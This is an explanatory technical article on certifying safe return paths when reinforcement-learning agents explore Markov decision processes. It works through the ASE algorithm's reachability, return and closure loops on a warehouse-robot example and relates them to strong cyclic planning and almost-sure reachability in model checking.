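# Checking that new state-action pairs lead back to the safe set in Markov decision processes

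## Why a new action needs a way back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. The agent can try everything in a simulator, but on a real machine one wrong action may wreck the equipment or hurt someone, and no later success makes up for that. A common approach to safe exploration is to give the agent a small set of actions that its designers know to be safe, and let it add to the set as it learns. Before it adds an action, the agent has to establish that it can return safely from every state the action may lead to.

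*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots on slippery or unfamiliar ground, still requires a way back. It counts a state as completely safe only if the state is harmless in itself, the robot can reach it safely, and the robot has a guaranteed route from it back to the starting set.

### States, actions and sets of pairs

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (such as a car's position and speed), actions (such as braking or steering left) and rewards (numbers that score each move). It also has a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. For example, a car that brakes on ice may stop or slide. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

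A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as taking the bus when it rains. A state-action pair, written (s, a), is a state together with one action available in it. Braking on ice and braking on dry asphalt are different pairs, and one can be safe when the other is not. The support of a pair is the set of next states with probability above zero. The support of a coin toss is heads and tails, even for a biased coin, if both can come up.

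Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, work with an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between −1 and 1, but not the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in s′ after taking a in s. A negative reward marks a dangerous state-action pair.

A set Z of state-action pairs is closed if, for every (s, a) in Z and every s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0, there is some action a′ such that (s′, a′) is also in Z. A closed set is communicating if, for each state in it, some policy that never leaves the set reaches that state with probability 1 from every other state in the set. For example, a town's bus network is closed if every stop where a passenger may end up has an onward bus in the network, and communicating if a passenger can ride from any stop to any other. Suppose the town adds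 a one-way shuttle to an airport where the only other bus circles the terminals. The network is still closed, because every stop has an onward bus, but it is no longer communicating, because a passenger who takes the shuttle can't ride back to town.

### Delayed danger

Refusing every state-action pair with a negative reward would not keep an agent safe, even if it knew every reward in advance, because a pair with a harmless reward can make later harm unavoidable. Roderick and colleagues call this delayed danger and give the example of a tightrope walker losing balance. The walker has not fallen yet, and the reward at that instant may be zero, but every available movement ends in a fall. The mistake was the previous step, which looked harmless by its own reward.

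Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) had already formally named such states "supercritical" in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition, one with a reward below a fixed threshold, never occurs. Their test case was a simplified gas turbine with two variables, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine when it grows too strong. At each step the agent can raise fuel by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. Humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level (subject to a small floor), so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5.

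A state can earn a high reward even when no sequence of actions from it avoids failure. According to the turbine equations, a turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 2 earns a reward of about 3.5, roughly three times the average that the best policy can sustain. If the agent then cuts fuel as fast as the rules permit, humming rises to 3.6, then 6.1, then 9.8, and the reward falls below the fatal threshold of −1 on the third step. Every other sequence of actions crosses the threshold by the fourth step.

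*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a patient state from which death follows with probability 1 whatever the treatment. In the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, the paper's method flagged 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients as lowering the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. These are estimates from past records, because the alternative treatments could not be tested. Dead-ends are a narrower category than Hans and colleagues' supercritical states. A state in which even the best available policy has a 1% risk of disaster is supercritical but not a dead-end.

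Roderick and colleagues define a safe set as a closed set of state-action pairs, none of which has a negative reward. A short induction proves that such a set protects the agent. Suppose the agent is in a state of the set and takes an action whose pair is in the set. Because the set is closed, every state where the agent can land has at least one action whose pair is also in the set. The agent takes that action, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never reaches a state where all its actions are dangerous.

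On the tightrope, the state "off balance" has no harmless action, so it cannot appear in any safe set. A state-action pair whose next state could be "off balance" cannot appear in one either, even if the chance of a stumble is one in ten thousand, because closedness depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are.

### Why the usual guarantees do not carry over

Many exploration algorithms come with a proof that the agent will eventually perform well. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these proofs tend to assume ergodicity, which here means that some policy leads from any state to any other. In the vocabulary above, the whole MDP is one communicating set. Under this assumption, an algorithm can simply favour whatever the agent has rarely tried. R-MAX, a standard algorithm of this type, adds the largest possible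 reward as a bonus to every transition the agent does not yet know well, so that the agent tries it. If the result is bad, the agent can leave and has lost only time.

Without the assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may not be able to recover from one of those trials. Moldovan and Abbeel give the examples of a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift. They also describe how a novice pilot of a model helicopter keeps a way back at every stage of learning. The novice starts by hovering low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off, and goes higher only with practice.

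A cleverer explorer seems unlikely to manage without the assumption, given a result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). The result concerns agents whose performance converges to the best attainable in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, and with probability 1, any given event either happens to it or becomes permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem requires that no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal reward forever. It also concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand, whereas an agent with reliable prior knowledge about its surroundings can rule some out.

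In such results, "optimal" means optimal from the agent's current state. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, even the best policy from there does just as badly, so Cohen and colleagues observe that a trapped agent counts as acting optimally.

### Something has to be safe at the start

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen tells it which is which. Trying either action could leave it with low reward permanently, but if it avoids one, it may miss the high reward. No learning rule can solve this "Heaven or Hell" problem. The paper lists three ways to avoid it, which are assuming that all errors are recoverable, supplying prior knowledge, and providing outside help. It takes the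 third approach, giving the agent a mentor it can ask.

The return-path approach relies on prior knowledge. Roderick and colleagues assume that the agent is given an initial safe set Z₀ containing its starting state. Without this set or something equivalent, such as advance knowledge of the transitions, no guarantee could cover even the first step. They also require Z₀ to be communicating, so that the agent can move around inside it and try things without getting stuck. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. However, Z₀ can be as small as a single safe state with an action that leads back to it, such as a parked rover that can stay parked.

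The agent starts with the safe set Z₀ and expands it through edge pairs, which are pairs outside the safe set whose state already belongs to it. An edge pair is an untried action in a familiar place, such as opening a side door in a room that the agent crosses every day. The agent can't tell from Z₀ what lies behind the door. To judge an edge pair without trying it, the agent needs knowledge that links that pair to others it can try safely. Roderick and colleagues provide this knowledge through analogies, which bound how far the dynamics of two pairs can differ. In their example, a tightrope walker learns about a high rope by practising on one a few feet off the ground.

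### Safe islands

Closedness alone would keep the agent from harm. If the agent could show that an edge pair leads into another closed set with no negative rewards, it could take that action safely even if it could never return. The return requirement therefore needs a separate argument, which Roderick and colleagues give in an appendix.

A safe island is a region that is safe to stay in but has no safe way back, or none that the agent has established. Suppose the skier's valley now has a warm hut and plenty of food. If cliffs and avalanche slopes block every exit, the valley is a true safe island. If a safe footpath leads out but the skier has no reason to trust it, the valley is a false safe island, though the skier can't tell the difference from inside the hut.

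The false island is the harmful case. Suppose the valley gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and a safe path of three steps with no reward leads to a place that gives 0.8 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth about 5.8. An agent with a strict safety rule cannot take the path until it has established that the path is safe, and for that it needs similar state-action pairs within its reach. By assumption, the initial set had many such pairs, but a small island may have none. The agent then can't learn that the path is safe, so it stays in the valley forever.

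This breaks the PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that Roderick and colleagues want. In their version, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, and the number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than a small margin ε below the best safe policy's stays within a polynomial bound. On a false island, the number of such steps can grow without limit.

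A true island, which has no safe exit, does not harm the guarantee in this way. Even the best safe policy would have to remain there, so an agent that learns to make the most of the island does as well as possible from that position. This depends on the scoring rule that Cohen and colleagues describe, which compares the agent with the best safe policy from the agent's current state. The rule therefore doesn't penalize the agent for choosing to enter the island. If the comparison began at the starting state, entering a low-reward island would count as a loss.

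Roderick and colleagues exclude true islands anyway, for a practical reason. An agent that wanted to admit them would have to tell them from false ones, and so would have to consider every possible island, examine all its possible return paths and prove that none is safe. Showing that one good path exists is much less work than showing that none does. They therefore define the target of exploration, Z_safe, as the set of pairs (s, a) for which some return policy satisfies

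With probability 1, an agent that starts with (s, a) and follows the return policy reaches Z₀ at some time and receives only rewards ≥ 0.

The agent gives up any good place that it can enter but not leave. For example, a rover must stay out of a crater with ideal sunlight if the slope is too steep to climb back up, even if it could work at the bottom for years. The guarantee does not include this loss because it compares the agent with the best policy within Z_safe, which never enters the crater either. This benchmark is wrong for a mission that is meant to be a one-way trip.

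Requiring return also makes Z_safe closed, because if the agent is certain to get back from (s, a), every state that (s, a) can lead to must itself have an action from which return is certain. Turchetta and colleagues require a return path to rule out states that pass the safety threshold and lie one step from the safe set but leave the agent with no safe action to take next. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require certainty and let the user choose the required probability of return.

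### What the agent needs for the check

To check an edge pair, the agent needs to know which pairs are dangerous and which states could follow the edge pair and every pair along the way back. Published methods differ in which of these they take as given. In Roderick and colleagues' method, the agent knows the dangerous pairs and has to learn the possible next states from data. In Turchetta and colleagues' method, the agent knows the single next state for each pair and has to learn which states are unsafe. In Shinde and colleagues' method, the robot also has to learn what is safe, but its transitions are random, with known probabilities.

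Even with both kinds of knowledge, the agent still has to search for return paths. When transitions are random, a return path branches at every step, and a single branch that ends in a state without a harmless action disqualifies the whole path. Roderick and colleagues start the search with all plausible candidates and eliminate those that fail.

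## Finding the pairs that can be added: reachable, returnable, closed

Roderick and colleagues call their method Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). The agent expands the safe set with a short procedure, Algorithm 2 in their paper, which it reruns whenever a new observation changes its estimates. The procedure starts from the current safe set and what the agent knows about possible next states, and finds every pair the agent can now add.

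Algorithm 2 tests edge pairs together and keeps those that jointly provide a way back to the safe set. Testing them one at a time would not work well, because pairs often depend on each other. For example, to certify a trip down a corridor, a robot needs a certified way back, and the actions on the way back belong to states it has never visited.

### The three loops

A pair outside the safe set is a candidate if its reward is not negative and the agent knows its support. The agent treats the support as known once the pair's confidence width (the largest total error that the data still allow in its estimated next-state distribution) is below τ/2, where τ, the minimum transition probability, is a known lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. We assume for now that the supports are correct. The candidates then go through three loops.

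1. The reachability loop collects the candidates that the agent could get to. It starts with the edge pairs. It then adds every candidate whose state is a possible next state of a pair in the collection or in the safe set, until there are no more to add.
2. The return loop starts again from nothing and works backwards. It adds a reachable pair if at least one of its possible next states is in the safe set or already has a pair in the returnable collection.
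3. The closure loop deletes any pair with a possible next state that has no action left, either among the surviving pairs or in the safe set. One deletion can leave another pair without support, so the loop continues until it finds nothing more to delete.

The survivors become the candidates for another pass through all three loops. When a pass deletes nothing, the survivors join the safe set.

The return loop needs only one possible next state to lead back to the safe set, whereas the closure loop needs every possible next state to have a surviving action. Neither condition is enough alone. The return loop would accept an action that leads back to the safe set nine times in ten and otherwise leads to a state with no surviving action. The closure loop would accept an action that traps the agent in states that have surviving actions but no path back to the safe set.

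### A six-state example

Suppose a warehouse robot is at its charging dock, H, and its safe set contains only the pair (H, stay). B is a corridor, and C is the far side of a door that sticks half the time. E is a yard whose gate locks behind the robot, and F is the bottom of an icy ramp. D is the edge of a stairwell, where the robot's only action is to fall, so that pair is dangerous and not a candidate. The other nine pairs are harmless in themselves, and the robot knows their supports.

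| Pair | Next states | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| (H, a) | B 0.8, C 0.2 | Joins the safe set |
| (H, b) | B 0.9, D 0.1 | Fails the closure loop in pass 1 |
| (H, c) | E | Fails the return loop in pass 1 |
| (H, d) | F | Fails the return loop in pass 2 |
| (B, r) | H | Joins the safe set |
| (C, r) | B 0.5, C 0.5 | Joins the safe set |
| (E, stay) | E | Fails the return loop in pass 1 |
| (F, x) | H 0.9, D 0.1 | Fails the closure loop in pass 1 |
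| (F, y) | F | Fails the return loop in pass 2 |

In pass 1, all nine candidates are reachable. The four actions at H are edge pairs, and together they can lead to B, C, E and F.

The return loop begins with (B, r) and (F, x), which can lead straight to H. It then adds (H, a), (H, b) and (C, r), which can lead to B, and (H, d) and (F, y), which can lead to F. These seven pairs are now returnable. The loop leaves out (H, c) and (E, stay) because they lead only to E, and no action leads out of E.

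The closure loop deletes (H, b) and (F, x) because both can lead to D, which has no candidate action. The other five pairs remain. For example, (H, d) remains because its only next state is F, which still has the action y.

Pass 2 shows why the algorithm has to start over. The pair (F, y) keeps the robot at the bottom of the ramp. It counted as returnable in pass 1 only because a robot at F could also choose x, and the closure loop has since deleted (F, x). When the return loop runs again, it finds (B, r), then (H, a) and (C, r), and stops. No path leads from F to H any more, so (H, d) and (F, y) are removed. The closure loop deletes nothing more, leaving three pairs.

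Pass 3 leaves these three pairs unchanged, so the algorithm stops. The new safe set consists of (H, stay), (H, a), (B, r) and (C, r).

If the algorithm had stopped after one pass, the robot still could not have come to harm, because the five pairs left after pass 1 form a closed set together with (H, stay) and none of them is dangerous. But the algorithm would have included F, which is a safe island. The robot could have driven down the ramp, and its only way back would have risked the stairwell.

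Deleting one pair can also make another unreachable. Suppose the robot did not have action a. Then (H, b) would be the only pair leading to B in pass 1, and (B, r) would remain after that pass because it leads directly home. Once (H, b) was deleted, the robot could not reach B, so the reachability loop would remove (B, r) in pass 2. Keeping (B, r) would not endanger the robot, but the safe set would contain a state the robot could never visit, so the set would not be communicating.

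### From some chance of return to certain return

The return loop checks only that there is some chance of getting back. At C the door sticks half the time, so no fixed number of attempts guarantees that it will open, but the robot still returns from C with probability 1. The proof requires the set to be closed and to have finitely many states.

In each new state, the return policy takes the action whose pair entered the returnable collection first in the final pass. That action has some chance of taking the agent either into the old safe set or to a state that entered earlier. A chain of at most n such moves therefore leads back from every new state, where n is the number of new states.

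Every move in the chain has probability at least τ, so from any new state the agent gets back within n steps with probability at least p = τⁿ. This bound may be tiny, but it is positive and the same for every new state.

Now suppose that the agent has not returned after n steps. Because the set is closed and the policy uses only pairs in it, the agent must still be in one of the new states. It therefore has a fresh chance of at least p over the next n steps, and again over the n steps after that. After k such rounds,

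P(not yet back) ≤ (1 − p)ᵏ.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so the probability of never returning is zero.

In the example, the robot gets from C to H within two steps with probability at least 1/2, and from B in a single step. After 20 steps, its chance of still being away is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Roderick and colleagues prove the same fact, their Lemma 5, slightly differently. Let q be the largest probability, from any state in the set, of never reaching the target. To miss the target forever, the agent must miss it in the first round and then miss it forever from wherever it is then. Hence q ≤ (1 − p)q, and since p is positive, q must be zero.

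The argument needs closedness because it relies on the agent being able to try again after a failure. A robot at F has a 90% chance of getting home with action x. If it could repeat the attempt after each failure, it would be certain to return. But a failed attempt leaves it at D, where it cannot try again.

The argument also fails with infinitely many states, even if the set is closed, because the chance of return may shrink as the agent moves away. For example, suppose the robot is in an endless corridor, where at each step it either returns home at once or moves one place further out. If its chance of returning is 1/4 at the first place, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it can return from every place, but starting from the first it has about a 58% chance of never doing so.

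### How long a certain return can take

Almost-sure return does not limit the number of steps. In a finite closed set, however, the average number of steps is finite, because each round of n steps succeeds with probability at least p, so the average is at most n/p. For the warehouse robot, a round trip starting with (H, a) takes 2.4 steps on average.

The average number of steps can also be impractically large. Suppose a robot starts at a wall and has to move 20 places along a line. Each step takes it forward with probability 1/4 and back with probability 3/4, except at the wall, where it always moves forward. The robot reaches the end with probability 1, but it needs about 5 billion steps on average. Algorithm 2 would accept this as a return path because its loops don't measure how long the return takes.

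Roderick and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that, in any communicating set, some policy can reach any chosen state with probability at least 1/2 within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. They argue that only contrived environments violate this assumption, and give the example of a walk with equal chances of moving forward and back, which they say takes exponentially long. That is wrong for a finite line with a wall at the start, where such a walk takes about n² steps on average to cover n places, or 400 steps for 20 places. The time grows exponentially on such a line only if the odds favour moving backward.

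A robot could meet the definition of certain return and still run out of battery before it gets back. This could happen in ordinary situations, such as on a slope where the robot slips back more often than it advances.

### What the lemmas establish

The algorithm finishes in polynomial time (Lemma 1). Every pass except the last deletes at least one candidate, so the number of passes is at most one more than the number of candidates. The nine candidates in the example could have taken ten passes but took three. The inner loops are limited in a similar way, because every round except the last adds at least one pair in the reachability and return loops and deletes at least one in the closure loop. The running time matters because ASE repeats the procedure after each new observation until it has sampled a pair a fixed number of times.

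The other results assume that the agent's confidence intervals contain the true transition probabilities. Under this assumption, adding the surviving pairs to the old safe set gives another safe set (Lemma 3). The initial filter admits only harmless pairs. The closure loop ensures that each possible next state of a surviving pair has an action in the combined set, and the old safe set was already closed. Since the agent starts with the safe set Z₀, the same argument applies to each enlargement in turn.

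The combined set is also communicating (Lemma 4). From any new state, the agent has some chance of returning to the old safe set, as the return loop checked. It can go anywhere within the old set, and from there it has some chance of reaching any new state, as the reachability loop checked. Closedness then makes each of these outcomes certain, by the proof above. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) describes the same property for sets of states that computer scientists call end components.

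Lemma 4 is also why a return path need only lead back to the current safe set, not all the way to Z₀. Once back in that set, the agent can follow routes it established in earlier rounds. The enlarged set contains Z₀ and is communicating, so the agent can always return to Z₀. Its safe set therefore never contains a pair outside Z_safe, the set of pairs from which safe return to Z₀ is truly possible.

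An algorithm that never added anything would satisfy Lemmas 3 and 4 as well. Lemma 6 excludes this. Take any edge pair from which some policy returns to the safe set with probability 1. If the agent knows the support of every pair outside the safe set that it might use on the way, Algorithm 2 adds the edge pair and the whole return path. (The formal statement omits the condition that these pairs be harmless, but the paper's outline of the proof includes it, and the filter at the start requires it.)

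To prove this, Roderick and colleagues show that no loop can remove such a path. All its pairs are candidates at the start. They are reachable because the agent visits them on a trip that begins with the edge pair. Each has some chance of leading back, since otherwise the policy could not return with probability 1. Every possible next state is either in the safe set or on the path, where it has an action. Since one pass leaves the path intact, the same reasoning applies to the next.

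The guarantee depends on what the agent currently knows. Suppose the robot did not yet know the support of (C, r). This pair would not be a candidate, so C would have no action and the closure loop would delete (H, a). The robot would then have no certified way to B, so the next pass would delete (B, r). The safe set would still contain only (H, stay), even though (H, a) leads to C only one time in five.

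### Strong cyclic plans

AI planning researchers worked on a closely related problem long before ASE. In their version, an action may have several possible outcomes, the planner knows what they are, and there are usually no probabilities. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error and may repeat steps, but the goal always remains reachable.

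The lecture slides *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) explain why some problems have no strong plan. A strong plan can reach the goal without visiting any state twice, so it always finishes within a fixed number of steps. But hitting a coconut may fail to break it, and a house of cards may collapse when it is half built. In both cases you may have to return to an earlier state and try again, and no number of attempts is certain to be enough.

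The sticking door at C works like the coconut. If the warehouse robot required a strong plan for its return, it could not add (H, a), because that action may lead to C, where the robot may stay for any number of steps. Requiring only a weak plan would be too lenient, since even (F, x) has some chance of leading home.

Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner give the exact condition in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners*. A policy is strong cyclic if, from every non-goal state the agent might reach by following it, continuing to follow it might lead to the goal. After (H, a), the robot may be at B or C. From B the policy leads to H, and from C it can lead to B, so the condition holds. After (H, d), the robot is at F. If it always chooses y, it never leaves, and if it chooses x, it may end up at D, so no harmless policy meets the condition.

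In these terms, Algorithm 2 adds an edge pair exactly when a strong cyclic plan that uses only harmless pairs with known supports leads back to the safe set from each of the edge pair's possible next states. Planners usually look for one plan from one starting state, but ASE looks for all such edge pairs at once to make the safe set as large as its knowledge allows.

A planner can also find these plans by building outwards from the goal, as *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes. It first adds states with an action that is certain to lead to a state it has already covered. In the example, it adds B, because r leads from B to H. It can't add C this way, because r may lead from C back to C. When no such states remain, the planner tries states with actions that might lead to a covered state, and checks that none of those actions'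 outcomes falls outside the plan. C passes this check, but F fails because x may lead to D.

A strong cyclic plan guarantees success only if the environment is fair. Patrizi and colleagues define fairness to mean that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. In an MDP this is true with probability 1, because each possible outcome of an action in a given state has a fixed positive probability.

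The proof of certain return depends on the MDP assumption that each attempt is independent of earlier failures, which may not hold in a real building. A door that sticks at random half the time will open if the robot keeps pushing, but a door locked for the night will not, and the robot can't tell the two apart after one failed push. If the model's state doesn't include whether the door is locked, the robot's return path may fail even if its supports are right on average.

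### Almost-sure reachability

Probabilistic model checking is a set of methods for automatically verifying systems with random behaviour, such as network protocols. One of its standard problems is to find the states from which some policy can reach a target with probability 1. The return and closure loops address this problem, with the safe set as the target.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an algorithm for it in their tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. It works with states instead of pairs. It starts with the set of all states, then rebuilds the set outwards from the target. A state is added back if it has an action whose possible next states were all in the previous version of the set and include at least one in the part rebuilt so far. The algorithm repeats the rebuilding until the set stops changing.

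With H as the target and D as a dead end, the first rebuild gives H, B, C and F. The second drops F because action x may lead to D, which is no longer in the set, and action y leads only to F, which is not yet in the rebuilt part. The third rebuild again gives H, B and C, so the algorithm stops. The harmless pairs outside the safe set whose possible next states are all in {H, B, C} are (H, a), (B, r) and (C, r), the same three that Algorithm 2 adds.

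In general, getting the same answer as Algorithm 2 would also require discarding the pairs that the agent can't reach from its safe set. Doing this once at the end would be enough, because all possible next states of a reachable pair are also reachable, so removing unreachable pairs never removes anything a reachable pair depends on.

Like closedness, the result depends only on which transitions are possible, as Forejt and colleagues point out. To guarantee return, an agent therefore does not have to estimate its transition probabilities precisely, as long as it can tell which next states are possible.

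Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, write the whole calculation as one formula:

νY. μX. T ∪ APre(Y, X)

T is the set of target states. APre(Y, X) is the set of states with an action whose possible next states all lie in Y and include at least one in X. The symbol μ means that X starts empty and grows until it stops changing, which corresponds to the return loop. The symbol ν means that Y starts as the set of all states and shrinks until it stops changing, which corresponds to the repeated passes. The result is the largest set in which every state has some chance of reaching the target while the agent is certain to stay in the set. In a model with n states, each process stops changing after at most n rounds.

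They also prove that, from a state outside this set, no policy can bring the probability of return arbitrarily close to 1. If the model has n states and its smallest positive transition probability is α, every policy has at least an αⁿ chance of never reaching the target from such a state. In the warehouse example, with six states and α = 0.1, this bound is one in a million, while the actual risk at F is one in ten. In a model with a hundred states, the bound would be far too small to matter in practice. The algorithm rejects a pair whether its risk is one in ten or vanishingly small.

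Faster procedures than Algorithm 2 exist for large models. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) reports that, for a model with n states and m transitions, the best method then known took time proportional to the smaller of n² and m^1.5. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) presents an algorithm whose expected running time is nearly proportional to the model's size. ASE repeats its check after each new observation, so these methods could speed it up, although Roderick and colleagues need only polynomial time for their guarantee.

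PRISM, a software tool for probabilistic model checking, runs a test of this kind, called Prob1E, before it calculates any maximum probabilities. PRISM's users supply the transitions as part of the model, whereas ASE's agent has to infer them from samples, and an error in that inference can make the check accept an unsafe pair. If the agent's data left D out of the support of (H, b), this pair would pass all three loops, and the robot would add an action that leads to the stairwell one time in ten.

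## How well the next states must be known

Whether return is certain depends only on which next states are possible, so an error in their probabilities matters much less than a missing next state. If each push opened the warehouse door at C with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5, the robot would still be certain to return, but the average round trip through (H, a) would grow from 2.4 steps to 22.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) relies on the same fact in games where several players move at once. Its algorithm takes the supports as given and doesn't use the probabilities. For each state-action pair, it computes the chance of reaching that pair before the game ends, assuming the least favourable probabilities the supports allow. The implementation gives every possible transition a probability of at least 0.00001, so that none becomes impossible in the worst case.

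### Ruling out a next state

An agent can prove that a next state is possible by landing in it once, but proving that a next state is impossible is much harder. Suppose a robot takes an action a million times and always ends up in the corridor. The action may have no other outcome, or it may lead to the stairwell once in a hundred million attempts. In the second case, the robot would still have a 99% chance of ending up in the corridor every time, so it can't use its data to tell which case it is in. More data doesn't solve this, because any number of trials can miss an outcome that is rare enough.

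*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) calls this the rare-transition barrier and removes it with a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Given such a bound, a finite number of samples is enough to observe, with high probability, a step that brings the agent closer to its target. The paper warns that observing such a step does not verify a certificate of return. Its certificates involve averages over the unknown probabilities, which the agent still has to estimate. Algorithm 2 avoids this estimation because it uses only the supports.

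Roderick and colleagues make the same assumption with τ. A finite MDP always has a smallest nonzero probability, so they assume only that the agent has a positive lower bound on it. If τ is 0.1, the assumption rules out an outcome that occurs once in a hundred million attempts. A given next state that has not appeared in 100 trials is then almost certainly impossible, because a possible one would have at most about a 1 in 38,000 chance of not appearing.

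It is less clear where τ should come from. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, call a known minimum probability a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. They point out that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and that a user can easily work out the bound for a model written in PRISM's language. There is no such description of a warehouse floor. Designers who choose τ for a physical robot are claiming that no possible outcome of any action, including an accident, has a probability below τ. This is a strong claim because accidents are often rare.

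### Confidence widths

A confidence width limits the L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities of all next states. For example, if the robot's estimates for (H, b) are 0.92 for B and 0.08 for D instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the L1 error is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

After n trials of a pair, the confidence width is

width = √( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n ),

where |S| is the number of states and δ_T is the chance that the true error exceeds the width. The paper says that the interval holds "with probability δ_T", but this should read 1 − δ_T. A smaller δ_T makes the interval wider, and the proof of the main theorem adds up the values of δ_T as chances of failure.

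The term 2^|S| − 2 is the number of sets of next states, excluding the empty set and the full set. The formula controls the total error by bounding the error on all these sets at once. The width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

By Lemma 2, if the confidence intervals are correct and a pair's width is below τ/2, the next states with a positive estimate are exactly those in the pair's support. When the agent has sampled the pair itself, an impossible next state never turns up, so its estimate is zero. A possible next state has probability at least τ, so if its estimate were zero, the error on that state alone would be at least τ, which is more than the width allows.

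For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and the robot has never seen (H, b) lead to D. It would estimate a probability of 1 for B and 0 for D, and its total error would be 0.2. If the width is correct and below 0.05, the error can't be that large, so D must have appeared in the data.

### Borrowing evidence through analogies

The robot can't collect these samples from (H, b) itself, so it has to borrow them through analogies. For this, the designers give the agent two functions. The map α matches each next state of one pair with the equivalent next state of another. The distance Δ, a number between 0 and 2, bounds how much the two distributions differ after this matching:

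Σ_s′ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s, a, s′, s̃, ã))| ≤ Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã)).

A distance of 0 means that the two pairs behave identically. The agent learns nothing from a distance of 2, because no two distributions can differ by more than that.

In the tightrope example, a state consists of a rope (practice or real) and a position on it. The map α matches position 4 on the practice rope with position 4 on the real one. Roderick and colleagues assume that an action changes the walker's position the same way on both ropes, so Δ is 0. Without the map, the comparison would be useless because positions on different ropes are different states. The two distributions would have no next state in common, so their distance would be 2.

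Algorithm 6 in the paper transfers evidence between state-action pairs. For each pair, it finds the pair with the smallest sum of confidence width and distance from the original, which is itself a candidate at distance 0. It then copies the chosen pair's estimated distribution and uses α to relabel the next states. The copy's error is at most the chosen pair's width plus its distance, so this sum has to be the new width.

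Suppose a step forward from position 3 on the practice rope has led to position 4 in 90% of trials and left the walker at 3 in the rest, and these estimates have a width of 0.04. If Δ is 0, the walker has the same estimates and width for the high rope before ever stepping on it. If the designers set Δ to 0.02 to allow for wind, the width for the high rope is 0.06. This exceeds the limit of 0.05 that applies when τ is 0.1, so the walker needs more practice before it can treat the support as known.

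Lemma 2 also applies to estimates borrowed from an analogous pair. If the sum is below τ/2, so is the distance. No next state can then be impossible for one pair while its counterpart is possible for the other, because the two probabilities would differ by at least τ. The supports therefore match, and the agent can infer the untried pair's support from the data on its analogue.

To guarantee optimality, Roderick and colleagues assume that for any edge pair in Z_safe, there is a return path on which every pair outside the safe set has an analogue inside the set at a distance of at most τ/4. The other τ/4 is left for sampling error. The tightrope walker meets this condition by learning to cross the practice rope, turn around and walk back.

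The paper's experiments use only the distances 0 and 1. In a grid world, two state-action pairs have distance 0 if they share an action and their squares are within five steps of each other. In a platform game, they have distance 0 if the character takes the same action on the same type of surface (concrete, ice or sand), or is in the air both times. All other pairs have distance 1, which is too far to help. The experiments therefore don't show how ASE performs when two pairs are only roughly alike.

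### What the evidence costs

The table shows how many trials a six-state world requires when δ_T is 0.001. These counts are calculated from the formulas and are not results from the paper.

| What the agent needs | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of τ/2, from the pair's own trials | 8,828 | 882,792 |
| Width of τ/4, from an analogue at distance τ/4 | 35,312 | 3,531,165 |
| Every possible next state seen at least once | 83 | 866 |

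Even the first row is optimistic, because δ_T is the risk for a single interval. ASE recalculates the intervals up to m times for each pair, so it sets δ_T to δ/(2|S||A|m), where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the risk allowed for the whole run. With six states, five actions and δ at 5%, δ_T falls to about 5 in 100 million, and a width of 0.05 takes nearly 17,000 trials.

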